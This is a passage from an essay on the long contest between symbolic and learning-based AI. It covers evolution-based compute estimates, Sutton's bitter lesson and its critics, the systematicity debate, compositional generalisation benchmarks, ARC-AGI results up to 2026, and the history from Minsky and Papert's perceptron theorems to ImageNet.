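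Other people have reached very different totals. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a draft by Ahuja and Schmidt that reviews the criticisms, lists several of these totals and adds two more.

| Method | Operations |
|---|---|
| Energy from the Sun, converted as efficiently as a human body does it | 2 × 10⁴⁰ |
| The same energy, converted as efficiently as a human brain does it | 6 × 10⁴⁰ |
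| Cotra's count of nervous systems | 10⁴¹ |
| The same energy, converted at the theoretical limit of efficiency | 10⁴⁵ |
| Cotra's count, with an allowance for selection effects | Up to 10⁴⁷ |
| A simulation of the whole Earth, molecule by molecule | 10⁶⁰ |

Shulman and Bostrom had made a similar estimate, assuming that the world contains about 10²⁵ nerve cells, about a tenth of them in insects. A very simple simulation takes 1,000 operations a second for each cell, so simulating a billion years of evolution would take about 3 × 10⁴⁴ operations. A detailed simulation could take ten million times as many. Even the lowest of these figures is enormous, though none is reliable to within a factor of a thousand.

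For comparison, the largest training run that Epoch AI, a research institute, knows of took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and it produced xAI's language model Grok 4. Cotra estimates that a human brain does about 10²⁴ operations in its first 32 years, so the run used about as much computation as 500 human brains do in that time. Evolution used 200 trillion times as much as the run.

Training runs for the leading language models have grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued, they would reach Cotra's figure in about 20 years, but much of the growth has come from larger budgets, which can't grow that fast for so long. Researchers could avoid some of evolution's waste, such as repeated mutations that are always lethal and the large amount of selection that goes into the contest between immune systems and parasites. Shulman and Bostrom thought the savings might be a factor of 10⁵,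 10¹⁰ or 10²⁵, and had no good way to choose. In *The Origins of "Artificial Intelligence"* (2018), the roboticist Rodney Brooks reported that decades of work on artificial life had not evolved even the rudiments of general intelligence. The argument is weak if it means that researchers will rerun evolution on a computer.

Yet models trained with fewer than 10²⁷ operations can already do many tasks that take people hours. They need less computation than evolution did partly because gradient descent gets far more information from each trial than natural selection does, and partly because they start from text that people have written. Whoever wrote "she put the umbrella by the door because it might rain" already had the concepts of objects, plans and weather, which took evolution and human culture hundreds of millions of years to produce. A network that learns to continue such sentences can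 pick up much of this knowledge without repeating the process.

A large but unknown part of the gap of 200 trillion comes from work that people and their ancestors had already done, so the gap overstates how much better gradient descent is than natural selection. Networks also aren't especially quick to learn from the text once they have it. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, trained on roughly as many words as a person could read in a hundred lifetimes.

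### What has actually become cheaper

Sutton attributed the bitter lesson to the falling cost of computation, but cheaper hardware accounts for only part of the recent growth in training computation. According to Shulman and Bostrom, ordinary computers took about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful in the years before 2012, which is about 41% a year. Companies have therefore had to spend much more to increase training computation fivefold each year. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took over three months to train. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that a single Microsoft data centre could repeat that training 23 times a month.

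Scaling laws support the argument in a way that Sutton didn't mention. They let people who train networks turn money into better performance fairly predictably. Cyc's builders couldn't do this, since larger teams usually got less done.

The other half of the third claim, that human analysis doesn't speed up, has held up less well. Cotra had expected better algorithms to make training about 30% more efficient each year. According to Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, efficiency tripled each year, while the computation available grew 3.6-fold. Human ingenuity contributed nearly as much as computation did, which is the main reason Cotra's forecast of human-level AI in the 2050s now looks too late. But the researchers were finding better ways to train networks and seldom needed a theory of how intelligence works, so the claim is safer if it is limited to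 that kind of theory.

### Brooks's reply

Brooks replied to Sutton's essay within about a week. In *A Better Lesson*, he argued that people were still putting their intelligence into the machines and had only changed where they put it.

Brooks's main example was the convolutional network, the standard design for recognising images at the time. Its designers knew that a cat is still a cat in another corner of the picture, so they made the network apply the same small detectors everywhere. A network that had to learn this from examples would need far more computation. Brooks also mentioned a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with some tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People know that stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white, so they don't make this mistake. Many more labelled pictures could fix the problem, but people would have to collect and label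 them. Brooks called it "sleight of hand" to leave this work uncounted.

He is right about the work, and Sutton acknowledges in his own essay that vision networks have convolution built in. But the designers of a convolutional network need to know only that a cat can appear anywhere in an image, while the author of a symbolic cat detector must also know how to recognise one. Even building in the knowledge that cats can appear anywhere has since turned out to be optional. In 2020, Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google applied a transformer to images with very little built-in knowledge of how pictures work. It did worse than convolutional networks when trained on about a million images, and better when trained on hundreds of millions. Sutton would have predicted this, but the result also shows that built-in knowledge helps when only a million images are available.

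Brooks thought the approach was too expensive to last. He noted that Moore's law was slowing, that a self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts compared with a brain's 20, and that only very large companies could afford the biggest networks. He underestimated how much those companies were willing to spend. He was right about the concentration of resources, since Epoch AI reports that five companies held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

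### Borrowed knowledge

Language models only partly fit the bitter lesson. They use a general method and a huge amount of computation, as Sutton recommended. But nearly all their knowledge comes from people, and Sutton wanted agents that can discover things as we do, "not which contain what we have discovered". A critic can therefore cite language models as evidence for the value of human knowledge rather than the power of search.

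Hillis had expected a thinking machine to borrow in this way. The "songs" in the title of his 1988 essay come from a parable about apes that imitate one another's sounds. The catchiest sounds spread, some become useful, and the apes evolve bigger brains to hold more of them. In this story, human intelligence is a partnership between a clever ape and the songs it inherits. Hillis guessed that a learned or evolved system would be like the ape, and that people would then have to fill it with human knowledge to produce "a human intelligence sustained within an artificial mind".

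Language models' borrowing of human knowledge doesn't matter much for which route arrives first. The logic route also had plenty of human knowledge to draw on. Its difficulty was that somebody had to turn that knowledge into sentences of logic, whereas a language model can use the text as people wrote it. The borrowing matters more for how far such a model can go.

Sutton himself came to doubt language models on these grounds. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that they learn what a person would say, not what happens when you act. Training a model on text about bicycle repair checks its predictions against the next word, but not against whether the bicycle worked afterwards. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, which would be another example of the bitter lesson.

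In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Sutton and David Silver, who led Google DeepMind's work on Go, suggested that such systems would act in the world over long periods and get their rewards from measurements, such as exam results or a resting heart rate, instead of a rater's opinion of an answer. Silver and Sutton thought that a system limited to human data would inherit human errors, so one trained on the writings of a thousand years ago would have explained physics in religious terms. They pointed to AlphaProof, which started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by people and generated a hundred million more by trial and error, with a proof checker to score them.

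Patel replied that imitation and experience work together, because a model that has learned from text has a much better starting point for learning by trial. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, added that animals don't start from nothing either. A newborn zebra can run within an hour or so, before it has had much time to learn how. He regarded training on text as a crude substitute for the evolution that prepared the zebra's brain. McCarthy had made much the same point about babies.

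The evidence so far favours Patel and Karpathy on how to start. Reinforcement learning needs a model with some skill to build on, and even AlphaProof began with human proofs. Sutton has a strong counterexample in Go, where a program that learned only by playing against itself surpassed an earlier one that had studied human games. But Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so a computer can play millions of games and score every one. This method is harder to apply in medicine, where few people would let a system learn from millions of its own mistakes.

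If Sutton is right, learning still beats logic, but with a different kind of learner. The argument would be weakened more if many important tasks had neither enough human examples to copy nor an easy way to score attempts. In *The Bitter Lesson*, a comment on Sutton's essay, the economist DeLong (2025) agreed that general methods plus computation keep winning, but asked which problems this holds for. All four of Sutton's examples were tasks where it is easy to tell whether the machine got the right answer.

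## The objection that networks cannot combine ideas as symbols do

Cheaper computation favours learning only if a trained network can acquire the abilities that human-level AI requires. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that networks lacked a basic one, the ability to combine familiar ideas in new ways. They were writing about the human mind rather than AI, but critics of neural networks have relied on the argument ever since.

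Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, started from the observation that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They called this property of thought systematicity. A tourist with a phrase book may know how to say only one of these sentences, but anyone who speaks the language can say both.

Structured symbols explain why the ability to think that John loves Mary comes with the ability to think that Mary loves John. In a notation like McCarthy's, the two thoughts are `loves(John, Mary)` and `loves(Mary, John)`. A system that can form the first already has the three symbols and the combining rule it needs to form the second. The meaning of each thought depends on its parts and their arrangement, a property known as compositionality.

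A network might instead have one unit for each thought. The unit for "John loves Mary" has no parts, even if its label does, so a network could have that unit and lack one for "Mary loves John". A designer could include both, but nothing about networks requires it, so this kind of network doesn't explain the systematicity of human thought.

A designer could also build a network whose states have parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that such a network merely implements a symbol system, much as transistors implement a spreadsheet. Brian McLaughlin put this as a dilemma in *Systematicity redux*. If networks can't explain systematicity, they are an inadequate theory of the mind, but if they explain it by implementing symbols, they are not an alternative to the symbolic theory.

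### John and Mary in four numbers

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky tried to escape the dilemma with tensor product binding, which he published in full in 1990. This method spreads a structure across a group of units so that no single unit stands for any part of it. It represents each person, and each role a person can play, as a short list of numbers, such as (2, 1) for John, (1, 3) for Mary, (1, 1) for the role of lover and (1, −1) for the role of loved one.

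Adding John's and Mary's numbers gives (3, 4) in either order, so the sum doesn't show who loves whom. Smolensky's method multiplies each of a person's numbers by each of the role's numbers to make a small grid, then adds the grids. Below, a slash separates the two rows of each grid.

| Thought | Lover | Loved one | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| John loves Mary | 2, 2 / 1, 1 | 1, −1 / 3, −3 | 3, 1 / 4, −2 |
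| Mary loves John | 1, 1 / 3, 3 | 2, −2 / 1, −1 | 3, −1 / 4, 2 |

Four units can hold either sum. To find the lover in the first thought, the network multiplies each row by (1, 1), adds up the results and halves them. The first row gives (3 + 1)/2 = 2 and the second gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1, so the answer is (2, 1), which is John. Using (1, −1) instead gives (1, 3), which is Mary. A fuller version would give "loves" a role as well.

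Fodor and McLaughlin objected in 1990 that the numbers 3, 1, 4 and −2 do not really contain John in the way a sentence contains the word "John", and that only a part that is present can affect what a system does. This seems to be mostly a dispute about what counts as a part, since the network can recover John from the numbers when needed. They had a stronger argument about explanation, which was that Smolensky had chosen a scheme that allows both thoughts, but nothing about networks required him to choose it. In *On being systematically connectionist* (1994), Lars Niklasson and Tim van Gelder listed several networks that supposedly met the challenge, but thought it generally unclear whether they did.

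### What the dilemma leaves open

Symbols don't guarantee systematicity either. A programmer could write a rule that allows only John in the first position and only Mary in the second, and the program could then form `loves(John, Mary)` but not `loves(Mary, John)`. Symbols make systematicity easy to get, but someone still has to choose suitable rules.

The dilemma shows that a system can't think as people do if it treats every thought as an unrelated whole, but not that networks must work that way. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, pointed out that the argument assumes networks have no structured representations, although connectionists had already made many attempts to give them some.

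Whether a network "merely" implements symbols also hardly matters to which approach reaches human-level AI first. If training on examples produces a working symbol system inside a network, that is still a success for learning, because nobody had to write the symbols. The important question is whether training will produce one.

### Marcus and the even numbers

In the late 1990s Gary Marcus gave a technical reason to doubt that networks could combine ideas as symbols do. He trained a simple network to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers, which end in 0. It learned to turn 1010 into 1010 and 0110 into 0110. A person who has seen these examples will usually answer 1111 when given 1111, but the network typically answered 1110.

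The mistake comes from backpropagation, which changes a weight only if the unit feeding into it is active. The last input was always 0, so its weights never changed, and the last output unit learned to give 0 every time. The network had learned each position separately, whereas a person learns the rule that the answer is `x`, whatever `x` is. Marcus concluded that a network needs some machinery for operations on variables, and that ordinary training would not supply it.

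This argument is sound for the kind of network he used. A transformer mostly avoids the problem because it applies the same weights at every position, so training on the first digit also affects how it processes the last. Its designers built in this weight sharing but did not have to write a rule for copying.

### Jumping twice

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested this objection experimentally in 2018. Their dataset, SCAN, pairs 20,910 commands in simplified English with the actions that carry them out. For example, "walk twice" becomes WALK WALK, and "jump left" becomes a left turn followed by JUMP. They trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one word at a time and were then the standard design for language, and kept some commands back for testing. The table gives the best result on each test.

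| Commands kept back | Correct |
|---|---|
| A random fifth | 99.8% |
| Those that need more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
| Those that combine "turn left" with other words | 90.3% |
| Those that combine "jump" with other words | 1.2% |

In the last test, the training data included "jump" many times on its own, along with "walk twice", "run twice" and similar commands, but the network could almost never carry out "jump twice". "Turn left" was easier because the action also occurs in other commands, such as "walk left", so the network had been trained to produce it in longer sequences. These networks combined words well only when their training had included similar combinations.

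Later results were much better. In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google gave a large language model 14 examples of how to break a command into shorter ones and solve those in order. The model got 99.7% of the long commands right, compared with 16% when the examples showed only ordinary step-by-step reasoning. It could evidently combine the pieces, although people had shown it how to divide the problem.

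Lake and Baroni themselves published a more direct answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn in 2023. They trained a small transformer on 100,000 tiny invented languages, with a few examples from each. A word like "dax" might mean a red circle in one language and something else in the next, while another word might mean "repeat three times". Memorising meanings was therefore useless, so the network had to learn to infer them from the examples and combine them. On a language it hadn't seen, it answered correctly about 82% of the time, compared with 81% for the 25 people who took the same test. The network also made mistakes similar to theirs, which its training had encouraged.

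The method reduced errors on the "jump" test to less than 1%. But the network still failed every one of SCAN's long commands, so the skill did not extend beyond the kinds of combination it was trained on. An ordinary network can acquire some systematicity from training, though Fodor and Pylyshyn were right that its design doesn't guarantee any.

### Small kiwis and an impossible river

In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested whether language models were reasoning or repeating familiar problems. They took 100 school arithmetic problems and made 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Most models did somewhat worse on the new versions. The team also added irrelevant remarks to problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but some models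 subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Such remarks lowered the score of o1-preview, then OpenAI's best reasoning model, by 17.5 percentage points, and that of one small model by about 65.

Desi Ivanova and colleagues argued that much of the first effect could be chance. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each of 100 independent problems, its score will usually fall between 72% and 88%. Some of the new numbers were also larger, which makes the arithmetic harder regardless of memorisation. The kiwi result is harder to dismiss, but without a human comparison group, nobody knows how many people would also assume that a remark in a school problem was there for a reason.

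In 2025 another Apple team, led by Parshin Shojaee, tested reasoning models on puzzles of gradually increasing difficulty. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of discs between pegs, and `n` discs take at least `2ⁿ − 1` moves. The models did well with a few discs, but then their accuracy collapsed to almost zero, at about eight to ten discs for the better ones. Giving them the algorithm did not help much.

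Alex Lawsen replied that the test partly measured the limit on output length. A complete answer for many discs can be longer than a model is allowed to write, and the models did much better when he asked for a short program that prints the moves. The river-crossing puzzle, a relative of McCarthy's missionaries and cannibals, had a worse flaw. It has no solution with six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three, yet the scoring program counted every answer to those versions as a failure.

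Part of the result holds despite these criticisms. One model could write all 31 moves for the Tower of Hanoi with five discs but couldn't solve a river crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in only 11 moves. Tower of Hanoi solutions are common on the internet, so the model may have relied on familiarity. But all these models are now several generations old, and ARC-AGI provides much more recent evidence.

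### ARC-AGI in late 2026

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the first ARC-AGI test in 2019. Each puzzle shows two to six pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. For example, shapes might fall to the bottom and the tallest one might turn blue. No two puzzles have the same rule, but all the rules use ideas that nearly everyone has, such as movement and counting. The test is difficult for symbolic systems because nobody can write down the rules in advance, and for networks because each puzzle gives too few examples for ordinary training.

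Puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, usually combine at least two rules. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small games with no instructions, so the player must discover both the rules and the goal.

Symbolic programs led at first. According to *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), the best entries in the first large contest, in 2020, mostly searched for short programs in specially made languages, and scores then rose gradually for several years. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of 1,455 teams in the 2025 contest, which limited computing power, still solved only 24% of the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

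Progress since then has been extremely fast. Two leading models from the spring of 2026 scored 0.43% and 0.18% on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. By July, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported 30.2%, along with 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2. The current scores in ARC Prize's *Results* are close to the maximum, but they depend on what a model can keep between moves. The standard setup lets it keep only notes that anyone can read, while the other also preserves its hidden reasoning. Faisal (2026) gave the scores for both in *ARC Prize 2026*.

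| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, readable notes | ARC-AGI-3, hidden reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | 91.3% | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

The cost is harder to compare with a person's. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's predecessor scored 62.7% with readable notes, for about $26,100, and 99.9% with its reasoning preserved, for about $18,800. Human players cost roughly $13 per attempt, plus $5 for each game they finished. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists another system, Tycho, as scoring 100% on the 25 public games for $2,986, which is about $119 a game. Tycho combines a model with a program that represents the game's rules, and tests that program against what happens in the game.

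GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of the levels, so it was not just trying everything. Its notes looked much like work from the symbolic tradition. In one game it recorded the lengths of moving parts and wrote plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", in a shorthand it had devised. In a separate setup that allowed it to run code, it wrote a program to find its way through a maze, added rules for combat and moving guards, and compared the program's predictions with what happened in the game.

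Such programs are also central to cheaper systems. The 2026 contest again limited entrants to modest computers with no internet connection, and the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose to 91.25%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard using four graphics processors for twelve hours. Several copies of a language model each write and test a program for transforming the grids, and another copy checks their solutions and revises the answers. On ARC-AGI-3, the agents keep files of rules they have confirmed and ideas they have ruled out.

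These results are strong evidence that learned systems can combine familiar ideas in new ways. They also fit the second half of Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma surprisingly well, since many of the systems solve puzzles by writing symbols. It is less clear how much the best models rely on symbols. These models score much higher when they can keep their hidden reasoning, but ARC Prize can't see whether that reasoning contains more of the same shorthand or something quite different.

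### AlexNot

*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) introduced AlexNot, a system that attempts ARC-AGI-2 without a neural network. Case and Danger described it as a way to find out what deep learning lacks by seeing how far a program can get without deep learning.

AlexNot looks for a program that describes the examples as briefly as possible. Listing a 10 × 10 grid cell by cell takes a hundred numbers. If every "after" grid is a mirror image of its "before" grid, a program that mirrors the grid is far shorter and makes no errors. A longer program is better only if it removes enough errors to justify its length. AlexNot finds such programs by evolutionary search, using hand-written pattern-matchers for basic ideas of the kind the puzzles use. It keeps a range of plausible programs instead of only the best one, and people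 can read all of them.

It solved 16 of the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles (13.33%). Each puzzle took 30 seconds on an ordinary processor and cost $0.000035, so all 240 hidden contest puzzles would cost less than a cent. Case and Danger compared the score with the top three in the 2025 contest, but those teams faced hidden puzzles, whereas anyone can study the public ones while writing a program. A fairer comparison may be with a small transformer that Mithil Vakde trained from scratch. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* reports that it also solved 7% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Larger networks do better. Faisal mentions one with 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, that reached 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard.

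AlexNot was more useful when Case and Danger combined it with NVARC, the neural system that had won the contest in 2025 with 24.03%. Together, the two systems scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. The two scores come from different sets of hidden puzzles, so the true gain is uncertain. Combining the systems still makes sense if they tend to solve different puzzles. Case and Danger do not want the field to return to purely symbolic AI, and learned systems now score above 90%, so AlexNot does not rival them in ability.

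AlexNot is more interesting for McCarthy's distinction because it is both symbolic and evolutionary. Its answers are explicit programs, but nobody works out those programs in advance, so it does not fit a simple contest between symbols and learning or evolution. Its preference for short programs should also make its answers easier to understand than Hillis's evolved sorting networks, at least on small puzzles. Others are pursuing the same combination. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), for example, describes work towards a symbolic ARC solver that uses evolutionary computation.

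### What Marcus thinks now

Marcus had campaigned for nearly a decade for AI that builds symbolic models of the world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that an OpenAI product now creates and manipulates such models. He thinks the key question is how robust this ability is. He expects the system to perform best where a computer can check the answer, and to have plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world. He was also disappointed that so little is known about how the system works.

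Marcus argued from his experiment with even numbers that ordinary training would not teach a network to handle symbols, and he concluded that designers should build in the machinery for it. The best answer to him is that GPT-6 Astra came up with its own shorthand while playing games, without anyone having to write a language for each game or even know the rules. A capable system probably does have to be able to work with explicit rules and variables, as Marcus held, but it seems that training can teach a network to do so.

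He can fairly respond that the model learned from mathematics and computer code, which people designed as symbol systems. Many of the strongest ARC entries also rely on an ordinary computer to run their programs, much as some mathematical systems rely on a proof checker. This is a good argument for combining networks with symbolic tools. It is a much weaker argument for the logic route that McCarthy and Lenat pursued, in which people had to state the knowledge themselves, because in these ARC entries a learned system writes the program for each new puzzle.

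The question about robustness is still open. ARC-AGI-3 has fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize does not consider a perfect score proof of human-level AI. A player can also test a guess about the rules by making a move, while someone considering a career change or a new law can't learn so quickly whether it will work.

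## How researchers changed sides, and where the race stands in 2026

The sociologist Mikel Olazaran, who interviewed people from both camps in 1989, found that most of the researchers who might have answered Minsky and Papert's 1969 book on neural networks had left the subject before it came out. In the usual story, long before Fodor and Pylyshyn raised their objection, the book drove researchers away by proving that networks could not compute exclusive-or, and the field gave up on them for nearly twenty years.

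### What Minsky and Papert proved

*Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) covers both the mathematics and the politics. Minsky and Papert's theorems concern networks with one layer of adjustable weights, like Rosenblatt's. His Mark I had 400 light-sensitive cells and 512 middle units, each connected to at most 40 of the cells. Minsky and Papert set a similar limit. They thought a perceptron was interesting only if it decided by adding up many pieces of local evidence, since a unit that received the whole image could make the decision by itself.

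They then asked how many points of the picture the middle units needed input from for a given task. To tell whether the number of black dots is odd or even, at least one unit needs input from every point. To tell whether a figure is all in one piece, some units need input from more and more points as the picture grows, and from many hundreds when the picture is 100 by 100 points.

Three long parallel lines show why local evidence fails in the second task. At each end, a short bar joins the middle line to either the top line or the bottom one. If both bars are at the top, the bottom line is separate, so the figure is in two pieces. If one bar is at the top and the other at the bottom, the figure is in one piece. Suppose that no unit can see both ends, and that the network answers "one piece" when its total evidence is above zero:

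1. With both bars at the top, the figure is in two pieces, so the total `T` must be zero or less.
2. Moving the left bar down makes one piece. This changes the evidence only from units that see the left end, by an amount `a`, and `T + a` must be above zero. So `a` is positive.
3. Moving only the right bar down also makes one piece, so the change `b` at that end is positive too.
4. With both bars at the bottom, the total is `T + a + b`, which is even higher than `T + a`. The network answers "one piece", but the figure is in two.

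The proof is sound, but people disagreed about its importance. Rosenblatt had already written that his simplest machines had trouble with such figures. His colleague David Block replied that people can't do these tasks at a glance either, giving the example of judging whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots. Minsky and Papert pointed out that a short program on an ordinary computer could do both tasks. Either side could use the theorem as support, because Block wanted a model of human perception while Minsky and Papert wanted a machine that worked.

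The book said little about networks with several layers. Its most influential statement over the next two decades was a guess about them, an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile." The book called confirming or rejecting this judgement an important problem.

### Who was left to reply

Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford moved to signal processing in the mid-1960s, where its learning rule was useful in antennas and telephone systems. A group at the Stanford Research Institute gave up neural networks when the funding for its machine, Minos, ran out in 1966. It hired one of Minsky's students and built a symbolic robot called Shakey. Neither group had worked out how to train a network with more than one layer.

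Rosenblatt kept working but could not get the money for a large machine. The US Office of Naval Research typically had $40,000 or $50,000 for a project, while the Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, could spend millions and had chosen symbolic AI. Rosenblatt also promised few applications when Congress was starting to demand direct military relevance. He died in a boating accident in 1971, on his 43rd birthday.

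*Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) reports that a small circle at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford received 75% of the AI funding from ARPA and the Air Force between 1964 and 1974. The armed forces had funded early work in both camps, according to *Communications of the ACM*, so symbolic researchers owed their advantage to receiving more military money.

In *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, Olazaran (1996) developed his account further, arguing that people came to read *Perceptrons* as a verdict on all neural networks because symbolic AI had by then become an institution with its own authority and resources. This is more convincing than the usual story, since the book's theorems covered only one layer. But his method rules out the main alternative explanation, technical superiority, in advance, because he treats superiority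 as a result of the controversy ending. His own interviews suggest that the technical problem mattered too. More money might have helped Rosenblatt find a way to train hidden units, though Marshall Yovits, who had handled Rosenblatt's Navy funding, thought a larger machine would have been pointless.

### The camps argue side by side

Symbolic AI had its own disappointments. American funders cut support for machine translation in 1966, and in the early 1970s they stopped paying for the robot Shakey and a large speech recognition project. A critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill led to similar cuts in Britain in 1973. Expert systems brought the money back in the 1980s, but their sellers depended on expensive workstations called Lisp machines, and the market for these suddenly collapsed as ordinary personal computers quickly improved.

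In 1988, shortly before symbolic AI's second decline, *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, published both camps in one issue, *Artificial Intelligence*. McCarthy wrote about mathematical logic, and Hillis contributed his parable of the singing apes. The connectionists had just become fashionable. Their manifesto, *Parallel Distributed Processing*, came out in 1986 and sold six thousand copies on its first day. Papert had attended a planning meeting for the issue in late 1985, where nobody suggested that connectionism would soon be the main topic in discussions of AI.

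Papert retold the history as the story of Snow White, with neural networks as Snow White and himself and Minsky as the huntsmen sent to kill her. He wrote that they had brought back a pig's heart instead of hers, because their theorems dealt with only one class of network. He admitted that he had felt some hostility and had wanted to stop funding for what he still considered misleading applications. But he maintained that he and Minsky had asked which purposes networks were good for, while everyone else wanted a general verdict on them.

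Papert applied the same question to the new networks, one of which had needed 2,232 rounds of training to learn exclusive-or. He thought the whole revival might rest on toy problems, with no theory to show that the methods would work at a realistic size, and he warned that networks "scale very badly". He was right that the theory was missing but wrong about scaling. No argument available in 1988 could have shown his mistake, which became clear only through experiments with vastly larger networks.

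Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher, and his brother Stuart, an engineer, used the issue to attack the basic assumption behind the logic route. They argued that Western philosophers had assumed since Socrates that understanding a subject means having a theory of it, and that symbolic AI had tested this assumption and failed on common sense. A child who plays with water and blocks for several years may learn what to expect in many particular cases without learning any general principles. If common sense is a skill of this kind, Cyc's builders were trying to write down a theory that doesn't exist.

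The brothers were hardly more confident about networks, which they thought were getting "a deserved chance to fail". Any set of examples fits many patterns, and people agree on which pattern is reasonable partly because they have similar bodies, needs and cultures. A network might have to share them to generalise as we do. Language models have weakened this objection considerably, since they have no bodies yet generalise in ways people find reasonable. However, they were trained on text written by people with bodies, and may have picked up a sense of what is reasonable from it.

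No contributor to the issue had a result that the other side had to accept. In the preface, the editor acknowledged that there was little consensus about AI's achievements or its potential.

### Two separate defeats

Cardon and colleagues measured the shift in the scientific literature. They used keywords to collect about 66,000 publications on symbolic methods and 106,000 on connectionist ones, then compared the citations in each group over time. Connectionist work led in the early years, symbolic work led from the mid-1960s until the early 1990s, and connectionist work led again from the mid-1990s.

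The last date is surprisingly early, because people who trained networks remember being shut out of the field in those years. According to Cardon and colleagues, these researchers had little institutional support between 1995 and 2007, and conferences kept rejecting their papers. One computer vision researcher recalled that when Yann LeCun, who had built networks to read postal codes in the 1980s, visited as a guest professor, nobody wanted to eat with him.

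The citations and the memories can both be right, because neural networks overtook symbolic AI in the literature while losing ground to other ways of learning from data. The keywords may also exaggerate the connectionist lead, since many engineers used small neural networks for forecasting or control and had no interest in human-level AI. Logic had therefore lost its dominant position well before deep learning succeeded, and much of the credit belongs to statistics in general.

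The chief rival to neural networks was the support-vector machine, which separates two classes of examples with the widest possible gap. Finding that gap is a "convex" problem, like finding the bottom of a single bowl, so the method is guaranteed to find the best answer. A network's error has many hollows, and gradient descent may settle in the wrong one, which critics treated as a serious defect. When the main machine learning conference refused the network researchers' papers in 2007, they ran their own meeting at a nearby hotel, where LeCun gave a talk asking who was afraid of non-convex functions. He argued that if a method works without a guarantee, the theory needs to change.

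Networks also did no better than rival methods on small datasets, so outsiders had little reason to put up with their faults. LeCun's colleagues remember him complaining that there wasn't enough data. Until somebody collected more, they could not tell whether that was the real reason or an excuse.

### ImageNet, 2012

The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues supplied the data. They began publishing their ImageNet collection in 2009, and it eventually had 14 million pictures, labelled by thousands of people they paid online. An annual contest used 1.2 million of these pictures in 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses about each new picture, and it made an error if none was right.

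In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network, later known as AlexNet.

| Contest | System | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Winner, with hand-designed features | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Winner, with hand-designed features | 25.8% |
| 2012 | Runner-up, with hand-designed features | 26.2% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 15.3% |
| 2015 | Winner, a much deeper network | 3.6% |

AlexNet's best entry used some extra pictures for training, but without them the error was still only 16.4%. A researcher interviewed by Cardon and colleagues remembered the shock in the room and slightly different figures, about 27% for the runners-up and 17% for the network. In this account, someone asked Krizhevsky whether the model would still work if an object moved within the picture, and he didn't understand the question. Li asked LeCun whether such networks were different from the ones he had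 invented in the 1980s, and he answered that they were exactly the same.

They were not quite the same, since AlexNet was far larger and used several new training tricks. Still, the exchange helps explain why the result persuaded people. Vision researchers had spent years designing features they could justify, and they would have won an argument about justification, but the contest scored how accurately programs labelled pictures. It was the researchers' own contest, with secret test answers and the same scoring rule for everyone. Progress from 2010 to 2011 had been 2.4 percentage points, and the network beat the next best team by 10.9. In 1969 a critic of networks could cite connected figures and a defender could reply that people find them hard too, but critics in 2012 could not choose the measure in this way.

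ImageNet favoured neural networks, though, because it supplied over a million labelled pictures and networks need a great many examples. It also measured only the ability to classify, which McCarthy had called "a very limited kind of learning problem" in 2004. The contest could show that networks were the best way to recognise objects in photographs, but not that they would reach human level.

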